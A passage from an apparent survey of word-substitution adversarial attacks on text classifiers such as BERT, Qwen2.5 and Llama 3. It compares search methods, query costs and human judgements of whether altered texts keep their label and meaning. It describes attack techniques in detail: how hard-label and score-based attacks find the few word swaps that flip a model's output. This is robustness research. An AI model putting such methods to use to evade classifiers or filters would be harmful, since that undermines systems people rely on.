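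Yu and colleagues provide a fairer test because they gave all attacks the same number of queries, 2,000 per text for classification and 500 for SNLI. An attack failed if it changed 25% of the words or more. They used four synonyms per word but otherwise kept most published settings for the score-based attacks, so the substitutes may still have differed. Their own attack, TextHacker, and TextHoaxer both use labels alone. These are the success rates against BERT in per cent:

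| Dataset | 2018 genetic attack | Swarm | Maheshwary et al. | TextHoaxer | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50.9 | 60.3 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Yelp | 36.6 | 47.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| AG News | 40.5 | 45.8 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 63.2 |
| Yahoo! | 64.2 | 64.7 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
| MR | 65.6 | 74.4 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| SNLI | 67.2 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues does better than both score-based attacks on the four datasets with longer texts. On MR it only matches the 2018 attack, and on SNLI it does worse than both. Its random start helps in long texts because it changes many words using one query each, whereas the 2018 attack uses a large part of its query budget on every generation.

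But that disadvantage depends on the population size. When Yu and colleagues ran the 2018 attack with 30 texts, it succeeded on 35.5% of IMDB reviews. With only four texts, it succeeded on 88.2%, more than any hard-label attack in the table, but it changed 9.4% of the words, compared with 4.8% for Maheshwary and colleagues' hard-label attack. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that Maheshwary and colleagues' attack succeeds more often than attacks that use scores.

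### Which later attacks kept a population?

Several later hard-label attacks improve a single text instead. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) represents the changes as a matrix of shifts in word vectors and optimises it for high similarity and few changed words. LeapAttack, which is unrelated to the swarm attack LEAP, uses labels to estimate which direction in the embedding leads towards a better text. HQA-Attack restores words more carefully, recalculating their order after each one. It then tests a random sample of five synonyms at a position and uses their similarities to guess which other synonyms to query.

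Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries and 50 synonyms per word. Against BERT on IMDB, the genetic attack changed 5.6% of the words, TextHoaxer 5.2%, LeapAttack 5.0% and HQA-Attack 3.6%. The order varied on other datasets, and LeapAttack did worse than the genetic attack on SNLI, but HQA-Attack changed the fewest words in every test.

The 5.6% is close to the 6.0% that Maheshwary and colleagues measured before their genetic step, and well above the 3.1% after it. With 1,000 queries, the genetic algorithm had probably barely started. A version of HQA-Attack that chose synonyms at random, without its usual guidance, also beat the genetic attack on all five classification datasets in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests on a CNN. When queries are limited, restoring words carefully seems to help more than keeping a population.

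*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) went further by screening texts before querying the victim model. The attack proposes one new word at a time and queries the model only if it accepts the new text. It bases that decision on the text's similarity and fluency, and on how often changes at that position have produced adversarial texts so far. With 1,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, LBA changed 3.7% of the words, while HQA-Attack changed 10.1%.

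The genetic attack changed 18.8% in the same test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found less than a third of that with the same nominal budget, but the two sets of results aren't comparable, because Guo and colleagues count the queries used for the random start and attacked different versions of the models.

Other attacks drop the random start. Zhu et al., in *LimeAttack*, argue that it limits the success rate and uses too many queries. LimeAttack starts from the original text, estimates which words matter, and uses beam search to combine substitutions. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same even when the other words change. It tests a group by varying the other words at random, and if the label holds, it attacks the group.

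Liang and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per text. These are their success rates against BERT in per cent:

| Attack | Population | Yelp | MR | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary et al. | Yes | 6.4 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 23.6 |
| TextHacker | Yes | 7.4 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| VIWHard | Yes | 8.2 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| TextHoaxer | No | 5.8 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| LeapAttack | No | 6.1 | 37.6 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
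| LimeAttack | No | 7.2 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 25.3 |
| PivotAttack | No | 9.7 | 47.5 | 30.6 | 25.8 |

TextHoaxer drops the population but does no better overall than the 2021 genetic attack, so dropping the population doesn't explain these results by itself. The two attacks that work outwards from the original text do best on MR and SST-2. No attack reaches 10% on the long Yelp reviews.

Some attackers kept a population and tried to make the search more efficient. *Efficient text-based evolution algorithm to hard-label adversarial attacks on text* replaces the genetic algorithm with differential evolution, another population method, to save queries. VIWHard, from 2025, uses a local model to find important words before its genetic search starts.

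TextHacker keeps a population of only four texts. It stores a weight for every candidate word at every position and updates the weights after both successful and failed changes. If a replacement keeps the wrong label, the new word gains 0.5 and the old one loses 1. If it restores the correct label, the new word loses 0.5 and the old one gains 1. In the second case, the position's total weight rises, and the search changes that position less often. Removing the weights raised the share of changed words on IMDB from 3.4% to 6.2%. Replacing the weighted recombination of two texts with ordinary crossover raised it only to 3.7%, so most of the benefit comes from recording which words matter.

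Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, found that population attacks can still be useful alongside a stronger single-text attack. They ran three attacks in turn on the same text with a shared budget of 1,000 queries, allowing at most 10% of the words to change and requiring a similarity of at least 0.9. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 73.9% of texts, compared with 19.0% for TextHacker and 12.5% for VIWHard. But against Qwen2.5, a large language model they had not trained for the task, VIWHard succeeded on 45.4% of SST-2 texts, compared with 18.5% for HQA-Attack.

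The best sequence Chen and colleagues found was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Two of these three attacks keep a population. Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for each task, the sequence beat HQA-Attack alone by 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points. They chose it with a genetic algorithm, NSGA-2, because they considered it impractical to test every possibility. But seven attacks give only 210 ordered sequences of three, and their settings allowed up to 330 evaluations, so they could have tested them all.

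## How many queries do these attacks need, and what do they buy?

Every query takes computing time, and a commercial service may charge for queries or limit how many a customer can send. An attack that needs 5,000 queries per text is therefore much less practical than one that needs 50. The settings of the 2018 genetic attack cap the number of queries it can make, and later experiments measured what it and the particle swarm attack achieve with the queries they use.

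### The cost of the 2018 attack

Perturb, the routine that changes one word, submits up to four texts to the victim model each time. Building the first population takes 60 calls, or at most 240 queries. In each generation, the attacker scores all 60 texts and then calls Perturb 59 times to make children, which takes at most 60 + 59 × 4 = 296 queries. A run of 20 generations therefore needs at most

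240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160 queries.

The attacker can avoid 1,200 of these queries, which lowers the ceiling to 4,960. Perturb has already submitted every text it returns, so the attacker can store the score instead of querying the model again. Stored scores also let the attacker stop as soon as any child fools the model. As printed, the algorithm checks for success only at the start of a generation, so it never checks the children of the twentieth.

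Perturb alone needs far fewer queries. Changing 20 words of a 100-word review, the most that Alzantot and colleagues allowed, takes 20 calls to Perturb, or 80 queries. This baseline succeeded on 52% of IMDB reviews and the genetic attack on 97%, so the extra 45 percentage points may take about 62 times as many queries.

Most attacks use fewer queries than the maximum. Liu and colleagues ran the original program ten times on every correctly classified test text of 10 to 100 words. It used an average of 2,257 queries per IMDB review and 2,989 per SNLI hypothesis. The hypotheses needed more queries, despite being shorter, because a failed attack runs for all 20 generations, and the attack failed on 66% of the hypotheses but only 5% of the reviews. The 34% success rate on SNLI is about half the rate Alzantot and colleagues reported, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

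### How the cost grows

Yoo and colleagues give growth rates for the number of queries used by the main search methods. W is the number of words in the text, T the largest number of substitutes for a word, p the population size, g the number of generations or rounds, and b the number of texts that beam search keeps.

| Search | Queries grow with |
|---|---|
| Ranked greedy search | W·T |
| Greedy search | W²·T |
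| Beam search | b·W²·T |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T |

Ranked greedy search decides the order of replacement in advance, for instance by deleting each word and recording how much the score changes. Ordinary greedy search tests all the substitutes again before each change and may have to change every word, so its worst-case number of queries grows with the square of the number of words.

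The swarm's extra factor W comes from the thorough mutation step in TextAttack, which Yoo and colleagues used for their tests. If 50 words of a review each have 14 substitutes, one mutation takes 700 queries, and a round in which all 60 particles mutate takes 42,000. The genetic algorithm would need 826 queries to make 59 children.

If greedy search has to change every word, the genetic algorithm should need fewer queries once texts are long enough, because its query count doesn't depend on W. With 60 texts and 20 generations, the two counts are equal when W² = 1,200, or at about 35 words. But if greedy search succeeds after five changes in a 100-word review, it needs about 5 × 100 × T queries, less than half the genetic algorithm's maximum of 1,200 × T.

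### Comparing searches in the same search space

Yoo and colleagues gave all the search methods the same substitutes and constraints. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 1,000 texts from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. Each attack used substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding, HowNet or WordNet, which makes 15 comparisons in all. A word could change only once, and any wrong class counted as a success. These are the results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

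| Search | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam of width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

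Greedy search beat the genetic algorithm in all three columns, using between a sixth and a third as many queries. The 2018 experiments did not include this comparison. The result suggests that the genetic attack had a large lead over Perturb mostly because Perturb was a weak baseline.

The genetic algorithm succeeded more often than the beam of width 8 in only one of 15 comparisons, by 0.4 points, and it used more queries in 11. The four comparisons where it used fewer queries were all on Yelp, which is consistent with the growth rates because Yelp has the longest texts.

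The swarm usually had the highest success rate. On average, it succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than the beam but needed 6.3 times as many queries. That ratio excludes one outlier, BERT on SNLI with embedding substitutes, where the swarm averaged 1,248 queries and the beam 18. Including it raises the ratio to 10.8.

The swarm's average gain of 1.2 points over the beam came mostly from the long texts in Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points. On the shorter texts in MR and SNLI, the average gain was 0.1. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for BERT on Yelp with WordNet synonyms, and there the swarm used only three times as many queries as the beam.

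A wider beam probably would not have closed that gap. Doubling the width from 4 to 8 raised the success rate from 65.9% to 67.3%. If each further doubling added as much, a beam with the swarm's query count would reach about 70%, well short of the swarm's 74.9%. On long reviews, the swarm seems to find adversarial texts that a beam misses. It is unclear whether the movement of the particles explains this, given the doubts about how TextAttack implements that movement.

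Yoo and colleagues also recorded success rates under query limits of up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets. On Yelp and MR, ranked greedy search did best with small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it with larger ones. Both population searches lagged behind. On SNLI, ranking the words was hardly worth doing, because scoring every word of a short sentence uses queries that could have gone into testing substitutes.

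Extra queries can also reduce the number of changed words. On Yelp reviews that every method had attacked successfully, with BERT as the classifier and embedding-based substitutes, ranked search changed 6.5% of the words, greedy search changed 3.4%, and beam search with a width of 8 changed 3.2%. Beam search changed the fewest words throughout the benchmark, so the population searches did not make smaller changes either, despite their higher query counts.

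### Equal rounds are not equal queries

Zang and colleagues concluded that the swarm is more efficient than the genetic algorithm. They varied the maximum number of rounds and the population size, and the swarm succeeded more often at every setting, especially when both were small. Yoo and colleagues found that the swarm used more queries in most tests. The results are compatible because one search can use far more queries per round than the other. For BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes, both searches had populations of 60 and ran for up to 20 rounds, but the swarm used four times as many queries and its success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher.

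The swarm that Zang and colleagues tested probably used far fewer queries than the one in the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues ran the original program against a BiLSTM on IMDB, it averaged 3,613 queries per review. Their own search, which tests every available substitute before each change, needed 2,220 queries to change about three words, so testing every substitute once must take roughly 700. If all 60 particles did that when mutating, one round would take about 40,000 queries. Yet the successful texts had more than 4% of their words changed, so most attacks must have gone beyond the first population. The original program therefore can't have tested every position in every mutation, and the factor W seems to belong to the later implementation.

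It is therefore unclear how efficiently the original particle-swarm attack uses queries. Zang and colleagues' comparison counts rounds instead of queries, and Yoo and colleagues' benchmark uses a mutation step that needs more queries than the original. Running both original programs with the same substitutes and the same query limit would answer the question.

Query averages also depend on which attacks they include. Yoo and colleagues averaged over successful attacks only, and Singh and colleagues may have done the same for GAversary, while Liu and colleagues included failures. Leaving out failures makes a search look more efficient if it uses many queries before failing.

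### Short texts leave little to search

An attacker may not need a search method for a short text. If a nine-word SNLI hypothesis has eight substitutes for every word and at most two words can change, there are 9 × 8 = 72 versions with one change. Two changes can fall on any of 36 pairs of positions, with 8 × 8 choices for each pair, which gives 2,304 more. The total is 2,376, less than half of the genetic attack's maximum of 4,960 queries, even when that attack stores scores. An attacker allowed that many queries could test every version and learn whether any of them fools the model.

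The genetic attack can use more queries than this and still fail to find a text that fools the model. In Liu and colleagues' SNLI tests, it succeeded on 33.8% of hypotheses with an average of 2,989 queries, while their simpler search succeeded on 42.8% with 128. The limit on changed words probably explains much of the difference. After two or three generations, most members of the genetic population have too many changed words to count as successes, so the other 17 generations are largely wasted.

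Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, and in their tests the stronger searches did almost equally well on SNLI:

| Search | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19.8% (7) | 87.3% (77) | 49.6% (19) |
| Beam of width 8 | 20.1% (18) | 89.4% (125) | 52.6% (49) |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.0% (78) | 89.0% (477) | 52.2% (250) |
| Particle swarm | 20.1% (1,248) | 89.1% (398) | 51.9% (975) |

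The most likely explanation is that all of them find nearly every adversarial text there is. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted the substitutes that the embedding constraints leave. The attacks in the first column accept a substitute only if its cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.9. Words in the embedding have 0.72 neighbours that close on average, or 2.63 counting only words that have at least one. Rules on part of speech and sentence similarity then remove some of those.

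Berger and colleagues also tried random sampling. Their program goes through the words in random order, tries a random allowed substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Against BERT on MR, with the strict constraints, this succeeded on 17.3% of texts with an average of 15 queries. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 19.4% and the swarm on 22.0%, each with about 2,500 queries. The random method had the advantage that it could change the same word more than once.

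Without constraints, and with 50 neighbours for every word, random sampling succeeded on 98.7% of MR texts with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words. Greedy search changed 9.2% with 1,112 queries, and the genetic algorithm changed 10.3% with 2,579. In a loose search space, then, the main benefit of additional queries is that fewer words are changed.

Berger and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks are a poor test of search methods, because the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints leave too small a search space. That seems right for SNLI and for MR under the strict embedding constraints. It is less convincing for Yelp, where success rates for WordNet-synonym attacks on BERT ranged from 54% to 75%.

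### Local search

The simpler search by Liu and colleagues is a local search that starts from the original text. At each step, it tests every way to replace an original word, restore one, or exchange one substitute for another, then makes the change that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score. Ordinary greedy search, which only replaces original words, had lower success rates in their tests.

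If substitutions have diminishing returns, the final score is provably at least one third of the best possible score, or at least half if some word has more than two substitutes. For models that violate this condition, the guarantee includes a correction that depends on how badly they violate it. No earlier guarantee for this problem covered such models.

In practice, the guarantee is little help in predicting whether an attack will succeed. Liu and colleagues checked the condition on 300 texts, and it held for one. Even where it holds, half of the best possible score is at most 0.5, and an attack on a two-class model has to score above 0.5. The correction is also hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues calculated it for one SST-2 sentence by testing every altered version, which already finds the best one without a search. For that sentence, the guaranteed score was close to 0.5, and the local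 search came close to the true maximum.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Liu and colleagues ran the local search with the same substitute words and limits as the original attacks, and averaged the population searches' results over ten runs. Average query counts are in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Population search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | Swarm: 99.8% (3,613) | 99.9% (2,220) |
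| IMDB, BERT | Swarm: 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| SST-2, BiLSTM | Swarm: 93.7% (1,269) | 94.1% (295) |
| SST-2, BERT | Swarm: 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | Swarm: 72.8% (2,931) | 74.7% (246) |
| SNLI, BERT | Swarm: 76.4% (2,151) | 76.4% (233) |
| IMDB, LSTM | Genetic: 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| SNLI, simple network | Genetic: 33.8% (2,989) | 42.8% (128) |

Local search matched or beat population-based search in seven of the eight tests and used fewer queries in all of them. The exception was a test on IMDB, where particle swarm did better by 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues describe the reduction in queries as an order of magnitude in six tests, but their figures support that only for the three SNLI tests. On SST-2, population-based search used four to five times as many queries as local search. The difference was much smaller on IMDB with HowNet substitutes, because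 every step tests hundreds of substitutes.

### Learning which positions matter

Local search discards most of the information from its queries. After choosing the best change, it tests all the alternatives again. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a lightweight statistical model of the victim model's scores and uses it to choose the next queries.

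The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For any text that the attacker has not yet submitted, it gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. It treats two texts as similar if they share most of their words. The similarity of texts s and s′ is proportional to

exp(−Σ 1/βᵢ),

where the sum runs over the positions at which the two texts differ. The attacker estimates each βᵢ from past queries. A small βᵢ means that a change at position i tends to move the score a lot, so the search learns which words matter as it goes along. Ranked greedy search fixes its ranking at the start.

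The attacker then looks at texts one change away from the best text so far and submits a varied batch of those with the highest expected improvement. Fitting the model to n texts takes time proportional to n³, so Lee and colleagues split long texts into blocks of neighbouring words, work on one block at a time, and fit the model to only a selection of past queries. Once a text fools the victim model, the attacker uses a second phase to search for another adversarial text with fewer changes.

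They compared this method with the particle swarm, using the same HowNet substitutes. These are the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Swarm: success | Swarm: queries | Swarm: words changed | Bayesian: success | Bayesian: queries | Bayesian: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 90.9% | 6,299 | 17.3% | 90.9% | 403 | 12.4% |
| AG News | 67.2% | 65,860 | 21.2% | 70.8% | 5,176 | 15.5% |
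| Yelp | 98.8% | 86,611 | 10.6% | 98.8% | 283 | 8.2% |
| IMDB | 100% | 113,343 | 3.8% | 100% | 352 | 3.3% |

On Yelp and IMDB, the Bayesian method matched the particle swarm's success rate with about 300 times fewer queries and changed fewer words. The two methods had identical success rates in five of the seven HowNet tests, which include other victim models. Both had probably found nearly every text that could be successfully attacked, in which case the swarm's extra queries did not help.

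The factor of 300 would be smaller against a swarm attack that used fewer queries. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original program used 5,375 queries on IMDB, although the reviews had at most 100 words. Even so, no plausible correction would reduce the swarm's query count to 352. The AG News figures are high partly because Lee and colleagues included failed attacks in their averages.

The Bayesian method uses a large share of its queries to reduce the number of word changes after it has found an adversarial text. With WordNet synonyms against BERT on MR, it needed 25 queries to find an adversarial text and another 69 to reduce the changes.

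### Cheaper rankings

Other researchers have kept the ranked greedy search but reduced the number of queries it needs. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, first estimate the importance of words with a separate attention model, which needs no queries. To measure the effect of replacing a word, they group its substitutes so that similar altered texts fall together, then submit one text from each group. Compared with four earlier attacks, including the genetic attack and the swarm, each in its own search space, their method used 75% fewer queries on average, and its success rate was less than 2% lower.

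*PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting the least important word of a Yelp review changed the importance ranking of 72% of the other words on average, mostly by swapping words of similar importance. Its method therefore searches words of similar importance as a group instead of one by one. Against a CNN on Yelp with HowNet substitutes, it succeeded on 96.8% of texts with 1,065 queries. The genetic algorithm reached 97.1% with 13,469 queries, and particle swarm reached 98.5% with 51,341.

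An attack can also rank words by testing large pieces of text first. In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024), Ghosh and Rusert delete each half of the text in turn, keep the half that matters more, and divide it again until one word remains. Finding a word in a 200-word review this way takes about 16 queries instead of 200, but it may not be the most important word, so the attack may have to change more words. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compared the total queries used on full-length IMDB reviews. Against DistilBERT, the halving method used 484 queries per successful attack and testing every word used 425. Their best compromise, which starts by finding the most important sentence, used 362. All three succeeded on 98% or 99% of reviews.

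Belde and colleagues also attacked Llama 3, a much larger language model. Ordinary word-by-word ranking with WordNet synonyms succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews with 430 queries. They didn't test a population search, which could have raised the success rate by at most two percentage points.

### When a population still pays

Population-based search helps most when the text is long, the list of substitutes is restricted and the attacker can make tens of thousands of queries. Under those conditions, the particle swarm beat beam search by 4.5 and 7.6 points for BERT on Yelp. It gained only one point with HowNet, which offers many substitutes. Lee and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with the swarm only on HowNet substitutes, so it might also match the swarm in the harder search spaces with far fewer queries.

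Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that a genetic algorithm can be worth the extra queries on short texts too. On MR, it beat beam search of width 8 by 1.9 to 7.0 points in four tests, using two to five times as many queries. This conflicts with the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, where the genetic algorithm had no clear advantage on MR. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the genetic algorithm also changed more words than beam search, 11.2% compared with 8.5%, and its texts were the least similar to the originals of any method. It may have broken constraints that were enforced in the beam search, for instance during crossover, but the study doesn't give enough detail to check.

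Attackers with small query budgets have little reason to use population-based search when they can see the classifier's scores. The evidence is more mixed when they can see only labels, where typical limits are 100 to 2,000 queries. Researchers who test their own models can use more queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts and ranked greedy search for long ones, or beam search or the swarm for long texts when computing resources aren't a concern. The swarm can be slow, however. When Zhan and colleagues ran it against an LSTM on Yelp with embedding substitutes, it finished about 224 of 500 reviews in a week, or one every 45 minutes.

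## Do the altered texts keep their meaning and correct label?

An attack's success rate counts every altered text that changes the victim model's answer, including texts whose correct answer has changed too. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies gender. If an attacker replaces "she" with "he", the model should change its answer, so the attack has exposed no error. Researchers therefore measure an attack's validity by asking people to label the successful texts.

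A text can keep its label without keeping its meaning. If "dull" becomes "appalling", a review is still negative but much harsher. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine the reverse case with a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

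### How often do readers agree with the original label?

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers didn't label unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may be cases where they would have disagreed with the label even without the word changes. Such cases could even make up most of the 7.7%, because volunteers in the later study by Wang and colleagues correctly classified only 93.7% of unaltered reviews.

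In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary and colleagues had evaluators label a quarter of the adversarial texts without seeing the true labels. The evaluators' labels matched the true ones for 96% of the IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI pairs. The paper doesn't report how many evaluators took part or how often their labels matched on unaltered texts.

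Zang and colleagues got much lower figures on the short sentences of SST-2. For each attack, they sampled 200 adversarial texts, had three workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk label each one, and took the majority answer. Validity ranged from 65.5% to 74.5%, compared with 90% for untouched sentences. All three attacks scored significantly below the untouched sentences, but Zang and colleagues' own attack did not differ significantly from the other two. With samples of this size, two attacks would have to differ by about nine points for the difference to be statistically significant, so we can't rank them from this study.

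The largest independent study is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). It ran nine attacks from TextAttack on classifiers of film and business reviews, using texts of at most 50 words, and surveyed 378 people. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts. Validity was close to that of unaltered texts for IGA and for the genetic attack with the fixed substitute lists of Jia and colleagues, but 25 points lower for the sememe-based swarm.

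That comparison somewhat disadvantages the swarm attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their samples evenly over different levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, but the two genetic attacks can't change more than 20%. Participants therefore saw swarm texts with far more changes than the attack usually makes. However, the share of changed words had no measurable effect on validity, so the looser substitutes from HowNet are probably the main reason for the swarm attack's lower validity.

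Two other studies used IMDB reviews. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and had independent raters score each review's sentiment from 1 to 5. They counted the sentiment as preserved if the average score was on the correct side of 3. In 2026, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts per dataset from each of five hard-label attacks, including the genetic one by Maheshwary and colleagues.

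| Study | Texts | Attack | Label kept | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | IMDB | 2018 genetic | 92.3% | – |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | IMDB | Hard-label genetic | 96% | – |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | SNLI | Hard-label genetic | 92% | – |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB | Genetic, fixed lists | 86% | – |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB | Sememe-based swarm | 82% | – |
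| Zang and colleagues | SST-2 | 2018 genetic | 65.5%, 74.5% | 90.0% |
| Zang and colleagues | SST-2 | Sememe-based swarm | 70.5%, 72.0% | 90.0% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews up to 50 words | Genetic, fixed lists | 84.2% | 88.8% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews up to 50 words | IGA | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews up to 50 words | Sememe-based swarm | 63.5% | 88.8% |
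| Guo and colleagues | MR | Hard-label genetic, 100 queries | 62.8% | – |
| Guo and colleagues | IMDB | Hard-label genetic, 700 queries | 64.4% | – |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for attacks on a BiLSTM and the second for attacks on BERT.

### Why the figures differ

Text length matters because a long review usually repeats its verdict, while a 17-word sentence may have only one word that shows whether the writer liked the film. In one review from the study by Mozes and colleagues, the particle-swarm attack changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the deepest movies". The new phrase sounds like praise, but the raters still gave the review the most negative score possible because plenty of other criticism remained.

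The counting method probably doesn't explain the low SST-2 figures. Alzantot and colleagues counted every answer separately, while Zang and colleagues took a majority vote, which should raise an attack's figure if most readers still see the original sentiment. If each of three readers independently gives the original label 85% of the time, the majority does so 94% of the time. Carelessness doesn't explain the figures well either, since the crowdworkers agreed with the labels of 90% of the unaltered sentences.

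Hard-label attacks leave more words changed when they have fewer queries. Maheshwary and colleagues let their attack run long enough to reduce the changes to about 3% of the words in an IMDB review. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the same attack ran out of queries with 20% of the words still changed, so the volunteers read texts that still contained many of the random swaps from the start of the search. This would explain much of the fall from 96% to 64.4%.

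The number of changed words may not fully explain the difference in validity between attacks. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a large language model, label texts from a test with only 400 queries per IMDB review. The genetic attack changed 23% of the words, and GPT-4o gave 61% of its texts the original label. LeapAttack changed 20% of the words, and GPT-4o gave the original label to 89% of its texts. A 3-point difference in words changed is unlikely to account for a 28-point gap in validity, which Guo and colleagues don't explain.

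### Does the meaning survive?

Alzantot and colleagues also asked their volunteers to compare 100 altered reviews with the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which is much closer to the middle of the scale, 2.5, than to 1, though they describe the difference as small.

Asking people whether two texts are similar also favours the attacker, because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if a few changed words give them different meanings, as Morris and colleagues point out. They showed people adversarial reviews from the 2018 attack and asked how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each pair. The reviews averaged 2.70, just below "not sure", compared with 3.28 for TextFooler, the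 greedy attack. Morris and colleagues propose that an attack should score at least 4 ("agree").

The high similarity ratings that Maheshwary and colleagues report are open to the same objection. Their evaluators rated each pair's similarity as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the SNLI texts averaged 0.90. When measured with the sentence encoder that guided the attack, the average similarity for SNLI was only 0.45. The two scales aren't equivalent, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much of the meaning survived.

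Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether each altered text preserved the meaning of the original, on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). They also asked participants who hadn't seen the original whether a computer had altered the text, and how clear its meaning was, from 1 to 4.

| Texts | Meaning preserved | Clarity | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, fixed lists | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5% |
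| IGA | 2.58 | 2.70 | 59.1% |
| Sememe-based swarm | 1.99 | 2.34 | 68.5% |
| Unaltered | – | 3.44 | 21.4% |

IGA's altered texts kept their label better than their meaning. Readers recognised the sentiment almost as often as in unaltered texts, but on average they rated the preservation of meaning near the middle of the scale. They also found most of the texts suspicious.

Zang and colleagues found a much smaller loss of naturalness. Their workers scored texts as 1 (machine-generated), 2 (not sure) or 3 (human-written). Adversarial texts averaged between 2.17 and 2.21, not significantly below the 2.30 for untouched sentences. But even the untouched sentences scored closer to "not sure" than to "human-written", so this question may have been a poor way to distinguish altered from untouched texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants could tell them apart more easily, perhaps partly because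 so many of the texts in the sample were heavily altered.

Results are far worse under a stricter standard that requires every word swap to be acceptable. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual swaps and then calculated how often whole texts would keep their meaning. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the outputs they analysed from four word substitution attacks on BERT did not keep their meaning. If readers accept each swap 80% of the time, and the judgements are independent, a text with ten swaps passes only 11% of the time. A film review can fail this test and still be obviously negative, so the result is compatible with the much higher validity figures.

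### What goes wrong with the substitutes

Some adversarial texts are good paraphrases. In one SST-2 example, Zang and colleagues' particle-swarm attack changed a film's "utter lack of tension" to an "utter dearth of tension". The victim model's prediction switched from negative to positive, although the correct label is clearly still negative.

Other substitutions change the word that carries the opinion. In an IMDB review that begins "One of the worst films of it's genre", the genetic attack replaced "worst" with "biggest", and the victim model classified the review as positive. The rest of the passage still suggests that the film has few good points, but the opening criticism is gone. In a sentence from MR, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which turns a complaint into faint praise.

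HowNet's errors are often of a different kind, such as replacing "pie" with "popcorn", although Zang and colleagues count many of the foods it lists for "pie" as appropriate. Such a swap is unlikely to change the correct label of a film review, since a review that mentions a character breaking a popcorn dish instead of a pie dish is no more or less favorable. But it does change the events described, which could change the correct answer in another task.

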